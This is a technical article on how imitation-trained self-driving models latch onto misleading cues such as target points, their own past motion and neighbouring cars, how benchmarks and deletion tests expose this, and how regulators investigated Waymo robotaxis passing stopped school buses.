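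Even a method designed to remove spurious cues can produce a model that learns to follow the car in front. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) compressed the positions of surrounding vehicles into 128 variables, then used a statistical test called Granger causality to find which of these caused the expert's speed. This test counts a variable as a cause if its past values improve the prediction of another variable. It selected two variables, which mainly described the positions of the cars in front and behind and the number of cars in front.

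The test identifies true causes only if the data includes everything that might influence the speed, but the speed predictor never received the colour of the traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left it out because there was usually at least one car in front near a light. The resulting model failed on 20% of routes in the training town, compared with 65% and 77% for two earlier models. But a failure meant hitting another car or getting stuck, so a car that followed the one in front through a red light without hitting anyone could still pass. The model has learned something like Traffic-World's tile, and the evaluation includes no scene in which relying on it is clearly wrong.

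### A route marker that pulls the car off course

Some CARLA models receive their route as a series of target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that these models learn to steer straight towards the next point. The expert in the recordings always passes through the points, so steering this way is usually correct.

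Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of a model called TransFuser, one with target points and the other with only commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of the average route, against 56% for the version with commands. It never strayed more than 30 metres from its lane, whereas the other version did so 0.86 times per kilometre. When the researchers forced cars out of their lanes, the models with target points planned a path back towards the nearest target point. Steering towards these points repeatedly corrects small errors, although the model has never learned how to recover from them in general.

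The same habit can be dangerous when the next target point is far away and around a bend. In night-time tests in an unfamiliar town, TransFuser and another model, TCP, cut across turns into the opposing lane. TransFuser also maps the surrounding road as a side task, and that map was quite accurate while the planned path was wrong. The network had therefore recognised the road but planned its path from the target point.

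Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the models depended on target points because one step averaged the network's internal map into a single summary, which discarded information about where things were. They replaced this step with a transformer decoder, which keeps that information. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Training on shifted and rotated camera views reduced these collisions further, to 0.10. The models still received the target points in these tests, so reducing their dependence on this useful cue did not require removing it.

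### Why a stopped car may never restart

A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so engineers often give a driving model several past images as well. These images also reveal what the car was just doing, which leads to the copycat problem.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied this in CARLA with 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert. The expert's commands rarely changed much from one step to the next. On scales from −1 to 1 for steering and acceleration, the squared change was below 0.001 in 69% of steps and at least 0.1 in 9%.

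Suppose a driver waits at a red light. A model can learn that when its recent images are nearly identical, the car is stopped and should stay stopped. That rule is wrong only when the driver moves off, and the light's change from red to green affects only a few pixels.

In an open-loop test, the model makes one error because of the rule. The human in the recording then drives off, so the next images show a moving car and the model predicts "accelerate" again. In a closed-loop test, the model's error keeps the car where it is. The next images are again nearly identical, so the model keeps the car stopped. It would accelerate if the images showed the car moving, but they can't show that until the car starts. The reverse happens when a pedestrian steps out in front of a moving car. The recent images show the car moving, so the model keeps driving and brakes late or not at all.

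To test whether a model was doing this, Chuang and colleagues took moments when the car was moving and the model's output was to keep going. They replaced the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. The standard model with history switched to stopping in 41% of cases, although nothing in the scene required a stop. Since the current image was unchanged, this is direct evidence that the past images determined the action.

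### History prevents crashes and causes stalls

The paper's supplement, *Resolving Copycat Problems via Residual Action Prediction*, breaks down the failures on a set of 25 routes, each driven in four kinds of weather. A route ends in failure if the car hits something or runs out of time. These are the average results per 100 attempts in the training town, over three trained copies of each model:

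| Traffic | Input | Completed | Collisions | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Current image only | 37.6 | 53.0 | 10.2 |
| Regular | Current and past images | 67.1 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| Dense | Current image only | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| Dense | Current and past images | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |

Adding history cut collisions by more than half in dense traffic and by almost four fifths in regular traffic. It also increased time-outs, many of which happened when cars stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. The value of history therefore depends on the context. It is of little use to a car waiting at a light, and may mislead it, but a car closing in on the vehicle ahead needs history to judge the gap. This need was especially strong here because Chuang and colleagues withheld the car's own speed.

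The increase in time-outs overstates the harm because, as the supplement warns, a car that crashes early cannot run out of time later. Among attempts without a collision, the time-out rate in dense traffic was 47% without history and 52% with it. In regular traffic, it was 22% without history and 25% with it. This comparison is also imperfect, because the cars that avoided a crash without history may have had easier routes. The test with copied images is better evidence of the copycat problem than the time-outs are.

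In a modified model, one part processes the past images and is trained to predict only how the expert's action will change, so storing the last action is of little use. Another part combines this information with the current image to select an action. In dense traffic, this model completed 52% of routes, collided on 25% and timed out on 23%. Of the attempts that did not end in a collision, 31% timed out, compared with 52% for the standard model with history. The modified model switched to stopping in 16% of the copied-image cases, compared with 41% for the standard model. Much of the stalling therefore came from how the standard model used its history, and a different design could keep most of the benefit of including history.

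Another weakness in the benchmark's scoring is that a car can run red lights and still complete a route, as long as it hits nothing and arrives in time. In dense traffic, only 31% of the standard model's crossings were on a green light, compared with 66% for the modified model.

Samsami and colleagues show that a single failure count can be misleading. They counted a car as stuck if it barely moved for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. A baseline that drove at constant speed never got stuck but hit another car on 71% of routes. One variant of their model had collisions on only 4% of routes in the training town, mainly because it got stuck on 77% of them.

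### Newer closed-loop studies

These driving experiments used small networks, and all but the short 2024 report on traffic lights date from 2023 or earlier. Chuang and colleagues, for example, built theirs on ResNet-34, a standard image network with about 21 million parameters. The largest game-playing model that Yue and colleagues trained has 1.2 billion parameters, and their larger models generally depended more on the images. The older failure rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, even if the mechanism remains the same.

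In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving models in VISTA, a simulator that turns real recordings into realistic scenes in which the model controls the car. They varied the scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day and mix of road users, changing up to three of these at once. Moving from rural to urban scenes reduced success by about 31% on average, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and adding rain reduced it by 7%.

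The effects of combined changes were not additive. Changing to a city at night reduced success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, while changing from spring to summer and from day to night reduced it by 81%. One model, trained only on rural roads by day, succeeded 61% of the time in a city by day and 85% of the time in a city at night. It may have relied on something that misleads it in daylight, or the night-time routes may have been easier. Mallak and Maalouf did not plant a cue, so their results show where a model fails but not which cue is responsible.

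Mallak and Maalouf also compared models that received one image with models that received 16. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, succeeded in 57% of unfamiliar conditions with one image and 49% with 16. In the conditions it had trained on, its success rate was 100% with one image and 61% with 16. But an older type of network improved from 40% to 47% with a recurrent memory and 16 images. The transformer's result would fit the copycat problem, but they did not test whether the model was repeating its own actions. They conclude only that adding images naively is not enough.

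The largest gains came from using image features from networks already trained on large, general datasets. With these features, the average success rate stayed above 80% whether one, two or three conditions changed. The best version took about 2.4 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Another version took about 40 milliseconds per decision and still averaged 84% success.

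In Mallak and Maalouf's experiments, increasing the number of recorded summer drives from 5 to 14 raised success from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. They also report a larger gain of 11.8 points, but that compares 5 drives from spring with 14 from summer, so not all of it came from the extra data.

### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can show that a particular model will follow a neighbouring car through a red light. How often this would happen on a real street depends on how often real drivers run red lights beside the car, but in a simulator the experimenters choose that rate. The 98% figure in Traffic-World describes a dataset that Gupta and colleagues designed to cause confusion.

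The crosswalk is harder to simulate than the red light. In a simulator, a neighbouring car brakes for a pedestrian hidden from our car only if a programmer has given it that behaviour. How informative its braking is then depends on the programmer's choices, whereas on the road it depends on how attentive human drivers are. The scripted expert that supplied the recordings for Chuang and colleagues was given the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, so it never needed another car's braking as a warning. A model trained on its driving could still learn to use that warning, but the expert's driving is a poor guide to how people use it.

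These experiments also test a driving model without the safeguards of a commercial robotaxi, such as Waymo's separate check on each planned path. In a real car, such safeguards might block a copied action that causes a crash in CARLA. On the other hand, human drivers wave, creep forward and park badly, and a simulator may contain none of the cues that a model has learned from them. Recorded traffic contains these cues, but it cannot react to the model, and planners can score well on it when given little more than the car's ego status, such as its speed.

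## Tests on recorded driving data

Engineers can test whether a driving model relies on the wrong cues by editing recorded scenes. They change one thing that should not affect the driving and run the model on the original and edited versions. If the output changes, the model depends on something it should have ignored.

A model that ignored the road would also pass, so a good test includes edits that should change the output, such as deleting the car directly ahead. For both kinds of edit, someone first has to decide what should matter in the scene.

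### Deleting road users who made no difference

In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo left that decision to human labellers. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds recorded tracks of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Their models also received maps and traffic signals, and had to predict the recording car's path over the next eight seconds. This task is forecasting, not planning, but a planner trained by imitation also learns to reproduce a recorded path.

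The labellers watched 20-second clips and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and one vote was enough for a road user to count as causal, because wrongly deleting someone who mattered would spoil the test. On average, the labellers marked 13% of road users. The marked road users averaged 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users. The labellers often disagreed, and 24% of the marked road users had only one vote.

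Let *X* be the scene, *Y* the car's correct path and *f* the true relation between them, so that *f*(*X*) = *Y*. An edit Δ*X* is non-causal if it leaves the correct path unchanged, meaning *f*(*X* + Δ*X*) = *Y*. A model *g* is robust if no non-causal edit changes its output, meaning *g*(*X* + Δ*X*) = *g*(*X*) for every such edit.

In the main test, Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the unmarked road users at once. They also tried deleting only as many unmarked road users as there were marked ones, deleting everything that stood still, and deleting all the marked road users.

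Each model proposed six possible paths. The error measure was minADE (minimum average displacement error), the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. These are the results in metres for the three models that predicted only the recording car's path:

| Model | Error in original scenes | Error with all unmarked road users deleted | Average change per scene, up or down | Same, deleting equal numbers of unmarked | Same, deleting all marked |
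|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 (37.5%) | 0.062 (16.4%) | 0.153 (40.6%) |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 (26.8%) | 0.023 (9.3%) | 0.068 (27.1%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 (25.7%) | 0.042 (10.6%) | 0.122 (31.1%) |

Across all six versions of the models, the average change was between 25% and 38% of the original error. This is the study's best-known result. It counts both increases and decreases in error, but is easy to misread as a loss of accuracy. If the error rises from 0.4 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in another, the average error is unchanged, but the average change per scene is 0.1 metres, or 25%. Deleting the unmarked road users reduced the error in 43% of examples, and the average error rose by only 2% to 8%.

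In most scenes the error changed by less than 0.1 metres, but in some it changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by up to eight. In one scene, MultiPath++ predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road after the irrelevant traffic was removed. In another, SceneTransformer no longer predicted the turn the car actually made. Roelofs and colleagues suspect the models were partly using other road users to infer where the road was, even though they had a detailed map.

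Deleting 87% of a street's road users may also produce a scene that resembles little in the training data, and a model can fail there without relying on any particular car. The column for equal numbers is a fairer comparison. Averaged over all six versions, deleting the marked road users changed the error by 0.145 metres, compared with 0.051 metres for the same number of unmarked ones. The models therefore distinguished quite well between road users who mattered and those who didn't, but those who didn't still had some effect.

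Low sensitivity is not always a good sign. On a measure that compares the predicted paths with each other instead of with the recording, Wayformer's predictions changed least both when the unmarked road users were removed and when the marked ones were. It may therefore have relied less on other traffic.

Roelofs and colleagues used different shares of the training data to train a version of MultiPath++ that predicts every road user's path, and found that more data made it less sensitive. With 10% of the data, the average change was 0.448 metres, or 37% of the model's error. The change fell to 28% of the error with half the data and 25% with all of it. Sensitivity increased when a model trained for so long that it began to overfit.

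They also tried randomly deleting road users during training. Removing stationary ones with a probability of 10% cut the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and improved ordinary accuracy, with the error falling from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. When they also deleted moving road users, the average change fell only to 0.209 metres, and ordinary accuracy got worse.

In another version of the model, deleting only the road users that labellers had left unmarked during training reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres, or from 38% to 37% of the model's error. The expensive labels therefore brought little improvement.

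### Whether "did not influence the driver" means "ignore"

In later work on causally aware representations, Liu, Alahi and colleagues report that recent models already partly resist such deletions. The small changes in the equal-numbers test are consistent with this. There is also reason to think that even a perfect model would show some change.

Suppose the recording car is waiting behind a queue of five cars. Under the labelling policy, people were expected to mark only the car directly in front, since they did not have to reason about chains of influence. The test then deletes the other four. But the front of the queue is useful for predicting eight seconds ahead, because the first car to move off shows when the others will follow. If deleting these four cars changes the model's prediction, the model may have been using the right evidence.

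Another example is a neighbouring car that drives steadily over a crosswalk. A labeller would probably leave it unmarked, since it gave the driver no reason to act. But in the earlier crosswalk calculation, a neighbour driving on cut the risk of a hidden pedestrian from 1% to about 0.1%. A careful model should therefore be slightly more cautious without that car, even if the human would have driven the same path.

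The label also records influence, whether or not it was justified. If a driver creeps towards a red light because a nearby car did, a labeller who notices this should mark that car as causal. A model that copies the car would then count as responding to a causal road user.

Finally, each label covers a whole road user, while a model relies on particular facts about it. When our car is about to change lanes, the position of the car alongside is essential, but at a red light that car's speed should not decide whether we go. Deleting the car removes both its position and its speed. The labels work best for objects that no driver would use to choose a path, such as parked cars in a distant car park, and less well for the car in the next lane.

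### Planning from the car's own speed

A more drastic edit is to remove the view of the road and see how well a planner still scores. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) describe in *Driving on Memory* how this exposed a weakness in nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives whose standard test is open-loop.

In 2023, Zhai and co-workers gave a small network called AD-MLP the car's ego status, its past path and a navigation command, but no camera images. It scored about as well as planners that used them. In 2024, Li and co-workers also removed the past path and still got competitive scores.

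Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres a second. In three seconds it will travel 30 metres if the driver holds that speed, or 16.5 metres if the driver is already braking at a steady 3 metres per second squared. A network that receives the car's speed and acceleration can calculate both distances without any information about the road.

The network's plan is wrong only if the driver does something new after the prediction starts. Suppose a pedestrian appears and the driver begins to brake two seconds later. The plan then has no error at one and two seconds and an error of 1.5 metres at three, which averages 0.5 metres. SparseDrive, a full planner that uses cameras, had an average error of 0.89 metres when Guo and colleagues ran it on 81 nuScenes frames. A plan that drives on towards a pedestrian can therefore have a smaller error than a camera-based planner's average.

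These findings are much stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the planners. Li and co-workers showed that nuScenes contains many straightforward driving cases, where continuing as before is usually right. Because so few frames require a reaction, a planner may use its cameras well and still score no better than a network without them. Li and co-workers also checked whether the planned paths stayed on the road, which revealed failures that the average distance had hidden.

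A planner should not ignore ego status, since a car needs its own speed to work out its stopping distance. But in a recording, the speed and acceleration also reflect what a human driver has just decided after looking at the road, whereas when the model drives, they reflect only what the model decided a moment ago. This is the copycat problem, which an open-loop test does not detect.

### Replacing the cameras with memories

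Newer benchmarks try to prevent such easy scores. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. It scores a planned path by simulating the next four seconds, penalizing collisions and leaving the road and rewarding progress. In the first version, other traffic replays its recorded movements. On that version, a simple network given only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for the human driver and about 94 for the best camera-based planners.

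Löwens and colleagues tested whether a planner can do well on NAVSIM without any view of the current traffic. They started from DrivoR, a planner that compresses its camera images into 64 lists of numbers, proposes several paths and picks the one it rates highest. They ran its image network on images from earlier drives and stored the results with the car's position and direction. During the test, they gave the planner no current camera images, only up to ten of these stored results, all from within 20 metres of its current position.

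The memories show the shape of the road, the crosswalks and perhaps how crowded the place usually is. They contain nothing about who is there now or which colour the light is. The team then briefly retrained the planner to use the memories in place of images:

| Information given to DrivoR | NAVSIM, first version | NAVSIM, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 |
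| Ego status and a detailed map | 86.6 | 40.8 |
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 28.3 |

The planner scored 98.3 for avoiding at-fault collisions without any view of current traffic, compared with 99.0 with cameras. Löwens and colleagues looked at cases in which it stopped correctly at a crosswalk or red light. In most of them, the human driver had already started to brake, so the ego status showed the braking and the memory supplied a plausible reason to keep braking. The planner also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense, which mainly lowered its progress score.

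To check whether DrivoR had memorised the test streets during training, the team trained the camera version without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it only there. Its score on the second version of NAVSIM rose from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its results.

The memory planner did much worse when its own actions affected what happened next. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, starts each route with the car standing still, so the planner can't infer anything from the initial speed. The planner completed 9.5% of the 220 routes using memories and 30.5% using cameras. Five of the 21 routes it completed using memories came from one type of scenario, where another car merges onto a motorway and always slowing down beforehand is enough to succeed.

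RealEngine, another simulator, allows a closer comparison because it can run the same recorded scenes in open loop and closed loop. In the open-loop test, the planner scored 87.1 with memories and 86.6 with cameras. In the closed-loop test, the scores were 72.3 and 88.2. After the first step of the closed-loop test, the planner had to use the simulated car's speed and acceleration instead of the human driver's.

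When RealEngine inserted extra road users, the memory planner's score fell to 28.1, compared with 53.8 for the version with cameras. The version with neither cameras nor memories scored 39.2. It may have avoided some collisions by driving more slowly, since it had made much less progress on NAVSIM. The tests were small, with 14 ordinary scenes and 21 with extra road users.

A long closed-loop test is not enough if the roads are easy. In HUGSIM, a simulator built from real images, episodes with the memory planner lasted up to 56 seconds. The planner still scored 32.2, not far below the camera version's 36.4. The test's 87 scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

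Like the nuScenes results, these show what kinds of planner can score well on a benchmark, and the normal DrivoR may still use its cameras properly. But they weaken any argument that a planner understands traffic because it scores well on NAVSIM. In the crosswalk example, the memory planner would have information about the crosswalk ahead but could not detect that the car in the next lane is braking.

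### The same start with a different destination

Another test for copying keeps the car's recorded past but changes its goal. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) did this with the Waymo recordings in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They took 3,888 scenes with one second of recorded movement and searched the lane map for other places the car could reach by turning, going straight or changing lanes. This gave about 9,100 pairs of scene and goal. A planner that just continues its recorded movement should do badly on many of the new goals.

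They tested MTR, an imitation-trained model that proposes six paths, and a version that adds reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The models drove in closed loop, and the other cars reacted to them. A run counted as completed if the car came within two metres of its goal:

| Planner | Goals | Completed | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
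|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most likely path | Recorded | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation, most likely path | With new goals | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, path nearest the goal | With new goals | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Recorded | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | With new goals | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

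MTR's fall from 51.0% to 20.6% is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the model's input doesn't include the goal. Its most likely path leads wherever drivers usually go from that position, even when reaching the goal means turning off. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, so they also let the planner follow whichever of its six paths ended nearest the goal. It still completed only 30.8% of runs. It may have learned too little about unusual manoeuvres, or none of its six paths may have led to the goal.

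The label "stuck" is also misleading. It covers runs in which the car did not collide with anything, leave the road or complete its route, so a car that drove safely to the wrong exit counts as stuck.

The planner with reinforcement learning receives the goal and reaches it much more often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it improves both safety and adaptability, but their figures support only the claim about adaptability. With the new goals, it collided or left the road in 49.1% of runs, compared with 24.5% for the imitation planner that chose the nearest path. This difference may be partly because the imitation planner didn't attempt the difficult turns.

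### Checking one road user at a time

None of these scores shows which object a planner relied on in a particular scene. In their audit, Guo and colleagues try to identify that object by removing objects one at a time. They use a rule based on physics where the Waymo study used human labellers.

For each road user, the audit calculates a plausibility ρ between 0 and 1:

ρ = *c* × max(π, τ) × ω

Here *c* is the planner's confidence that it has detected the object, and π measures how much the object or its expected movement overlaps the car's path. The urgency τ is high when a collision is near, and ω gives extra weight to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. In its simplest form, the suspicion score is the object's influence on the plan multiplied by (1 − ρ). It is highest for an object that changes the plan a lot but could hardly affect the car. Objects with a ρ of 0.6 or more are never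 flagged.

Guo and colleagues first tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes with a mock planner they had built to brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. About 95% of the objects the audit flagged were ones the planner wrongly relied on, and the audit found 89% of all such objects. Flagging objects by their influence alone was right only 34% of the time, because real hazards also have a large influence on the plan.

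They tested only one real planner, SparseDrive, on the 81 nuScenes frames mentioned earlier. Removing one plausible road user changed the plan by an average of 0.046 on a relative scale, while removing an implausible one changed it by 0.005. SparseDrive therefore relied mostly on road users that could matter. But removing the most influential implausible road user in each frame changed the plan by an average of 0.048, slightly more than removing a typical plausible one.

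Guo and colleagues describe this as occasionally severe reliance on the wrong objects. The comparison exaggerates the problem because it sets the largest of about 40 values in each frame against an average, and with that many values, some will be large by chance. The effects may also add up. Removing all the implausible road users at once gave a stability score of 0.887, where 1 would mean an unchanged plan. In the Waymo study, deleting more road users likewise had a larger effect.

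The researchers then hid the flagged road users from SparseDrive, about 1.6 per frame. The average distance from the human's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the stability score improved to 0.896. They take the small change in distance as proof that this measure cannot detect reliance on the wrong cues. The small change could equally mean that the flagged objects had little effect on the plan, since the stability score also hardly changed.

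Hiding the flagged objects could also be dangerous. The neighbouring car that brakes for a pedestrian we cannot see is outside our path and not about to hit us, so its ρ is close to 0. The audit may therefore flag and hide that car, even though its braking is the only warning of the pedestrian.

### Whether stated reasons drive the action

Some newer driving models can generate explanations for their decisions. These vision-language models take in images and text and output text, such as a description of the scene followed by a decision. In principle, the explanation could reveal whether the model is braking for a pedestrian or for a car beside its own, but only if the explanation leads to the decision and depends on what the camera shows.

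Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if something had been different. They used five openly available models with about one to seven billion parameters. Each model processed videos of accidents and chose between stopping, slowing down and keeping its speed. One version of each model first had to write a statement such as "without that car pulling out, there would have been no accident". The other version had the same training without this step.

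The written step affected the models' decisions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed the most. With the step, its accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% in cases that called for stopping, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% in cases where it should have kept its speed. The other models shifted in the same direction, some only slightly. Oh and Lee trained two of the models further with rewards, and the shift remained in both.

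More caution would be welcome if the models had become better at recognising danger. To check this, Oh and Lee masked parts of the video from before the collision and counted how often the decision changed. They masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or some of the background:

| Model after ordinary fine-tuning | Cause masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
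|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no counterfactual step | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with the step | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| InternVL2-2B, no counterfactual step | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| InternVL2-2B, with the step | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |

People who took the same test changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked. Qwen changed its decisions about equally often whatever the researchers masked, with or without the written reasoning. InternVL2-2B was slightly more selective, but the counterfactual step barely increased its selectivity. Since masking some background changed about half of Qwen's decisions, many of them were probably already unstable. A small effect of the real cause would be hard to detect among so many other changes.

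Oh and Lee also estimated which parts of the image each word a model wrote depended on. Adding the counterfactual step hardly changed how much these parts overlapped with the object that caused the accident. In another test, they inserted text into videos of normal driving. Without the text, the ordinarily fine-tuned Qwen wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases with the step and 25% without it. Text about a hazard raised the 69% to about 72%, and harmless text raised it to about 79%, so the model became more cautious whatever the text was about.

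The stated reasons therefore influence the action, but they seem to do so mostly by making the model more cautious in general. For an accident investigator, a sensible explanation in the log is thus weak evidence of what the model relied on. An engineer would still have to remove the supposed cause from the scene and see whether the decision changed.

Oh and Lee also trained models on an existing driving dataset, again with and without counterfactual reasoning, and counted how often the planned path moved at least 0.3 metres to the side. In the 2,286 cases where the human driver moved that far, the model without the reasoning also did so 17.9% of the time, and the model with it 6.0%. This result relates to the nuScenes findings because a model that rarely turns can have a low average error on a benchmark where most recorded paths are straight. Earlier reports that counterfactual reasoning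 improves driving scores may partly reflect this.

Larger models or models built for driving may reason better than these five. Oh and Lee make no claims about closed models, because some of their measurements require access to a model's internal probabilities.

### From a changed prediction to a crash

A changed prediction may have no effect on safety. In the Waymo study, deleting the unmarked road users changed the predictions noticeably, but the rate at which predicted paths overlapped another road user hardly changed. The rate went from 18.8% to 19.1% for MultiPath++ and from 21.1% to 21.0% for SceneTransformer. A car also replans many times a second, so it may correct a bad plan before it has moved far.

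A small change can also be serious. A car that brakes half a second late at 50 km/h travels an extra seven metres, enough to hit someone on a crosswalk. A few such cases will hardly change an average over thousands of scenes. An open-loop test also cannot show whether the car would have recovered.

The models in these studies are also not the systems that carry passengers. SparseDrive has 86 million parameters, and MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer date from 2022 or earlier. Some of the models come from Waymo's researchers, but that doesn't show what the company's cars run today. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that such models may not be reliable enough on their own and that engineers should combine them with components that do not learn. Waymo says it runs a separate check on every planned path, which fits that advice.

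Even a deletion test of an operator's complete system could miss a model that copies the neighbouring car at a red light. In most recordings of a red light, the neighbouring car stops. If an engineer deletes that car, the model may respond to the signal instead and still stop, so its output doesn't change and it passes the test. A better edit would change the neighbouring car's track so that the car runs the red light. A model that copies that car would then run the light as well. The studies described here do not report this edit, although the Waymo dataset contains the recorded tracks needed to make it.

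## Investigations of automated cars on public roads

Unlike an engineer who edits a recorded scene and knows what changed, investigators of a real incident know only what the car did and have to work out why. They usually have video from outside the car, the operator's account and whatever data the operator hands over.

Two federal bodies investigate incidents involving automated cars in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and looks for defects that require a recall, which for a robotaxi fleet usually means a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and issues recommendations. Its recommendations are not binding, as the safety researcher Phil Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

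### A school bus in Atlanta

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car without a safety operator approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street, facing the bus's right side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then turned briefly right to avoid the front corner of the bus. It then turned left across the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and left again to drive along the bus's whole left side, past the stop arm.

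In *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, ConsumerAffairs quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach. That would be a failure of perception, which may explain why the car pulled out but explains less well why it then carried on past the stop arm.

NHTSA's description mentions no other traffic, so it gives no reason to suspect that the Waymo copied nearby cars. If the lights were out of sight, other cars waiting for the bus would have been a good reason for the Waymo to wait too.

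NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

### Waymo's explanation

Waymo later gave a more detailed cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), though not specifically for the Atlanta incident. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

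On this account, the car had noticed the bus, since it was already yielding to it, but the software then acted on a cue that was wrong for the context. A car should move out of the way of a city bus that is trying to pull out, but it should stay where it is while a school bus is loading children, even if it seems to be blocking the bus. The fault also involved Waymo's deliberate decision to make its cars avoid blocking buses.

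The car moved to clear the way for another vehicle based on a prediction of that vehicle's intended movement, which is different from copying. It is unclear from the recall report why the new prediction method classified the car as being in the way. Traffic flowing past the bus could have contributed, in which case other drivers would have influenced the car indirectly. Waymo could test this by removing that traffic from the recordings and rerunning the predictions.

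Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and reported the recall to NHTSA on 10 December. According to the recall report, the update stops the software from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus. The report also mentions other improvements around school buses, but not whether Waymo corrected the mistaken predictions.

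### Violations that this explanation may not cover

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents in a letter, which Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, mentioned in an email to Waymo. CBS News dates the letter to 20 November and reports that Waymo received its 20th citation on 1 December. Waymo therefore did not link at least seven of the first 19 citations to the fault. Those may have had another cause, or Waymo may not have finished matching them to its records.

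There is a similar gap in Atlanta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases since May, the latest on 11 November. Any cases before the August release must have had a different cause.

*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that five of the Austin violations happened in November, after Waymo had issued a software update. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since the rollout lasted until 17 November, but this cannot explain the violation on 1 December. The district's police chief told FOX Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025), that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it.

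Koopman points out that a stop sign on a school bus has a different meaning from one on a post, which suggests another possible cause. At a post, a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear, but at a school bus the driver must wait until the arm folds back. A model that treated both signs alike would stop briefly and then drive past the bus. Some of the Austin videos show this, but copying another driver or a mistaken belief about blocking the bus would look the same. Koopman does not claim to know the cause and warns against trying to anticipate the NTSB's findings.

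### Austin, 12 January 2026

The NTSB's preliminary report describes the Austin violation in which a remote helper wrongly answered "No" to a Waymo car's query about whether a school bus had active signals. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. After the Waymo sent its query, but before the helper in Novi, Michigan, answered, a fourth vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. The Waymo then drove past the bus, followed by the vehicle behind it, bringing the total to six.

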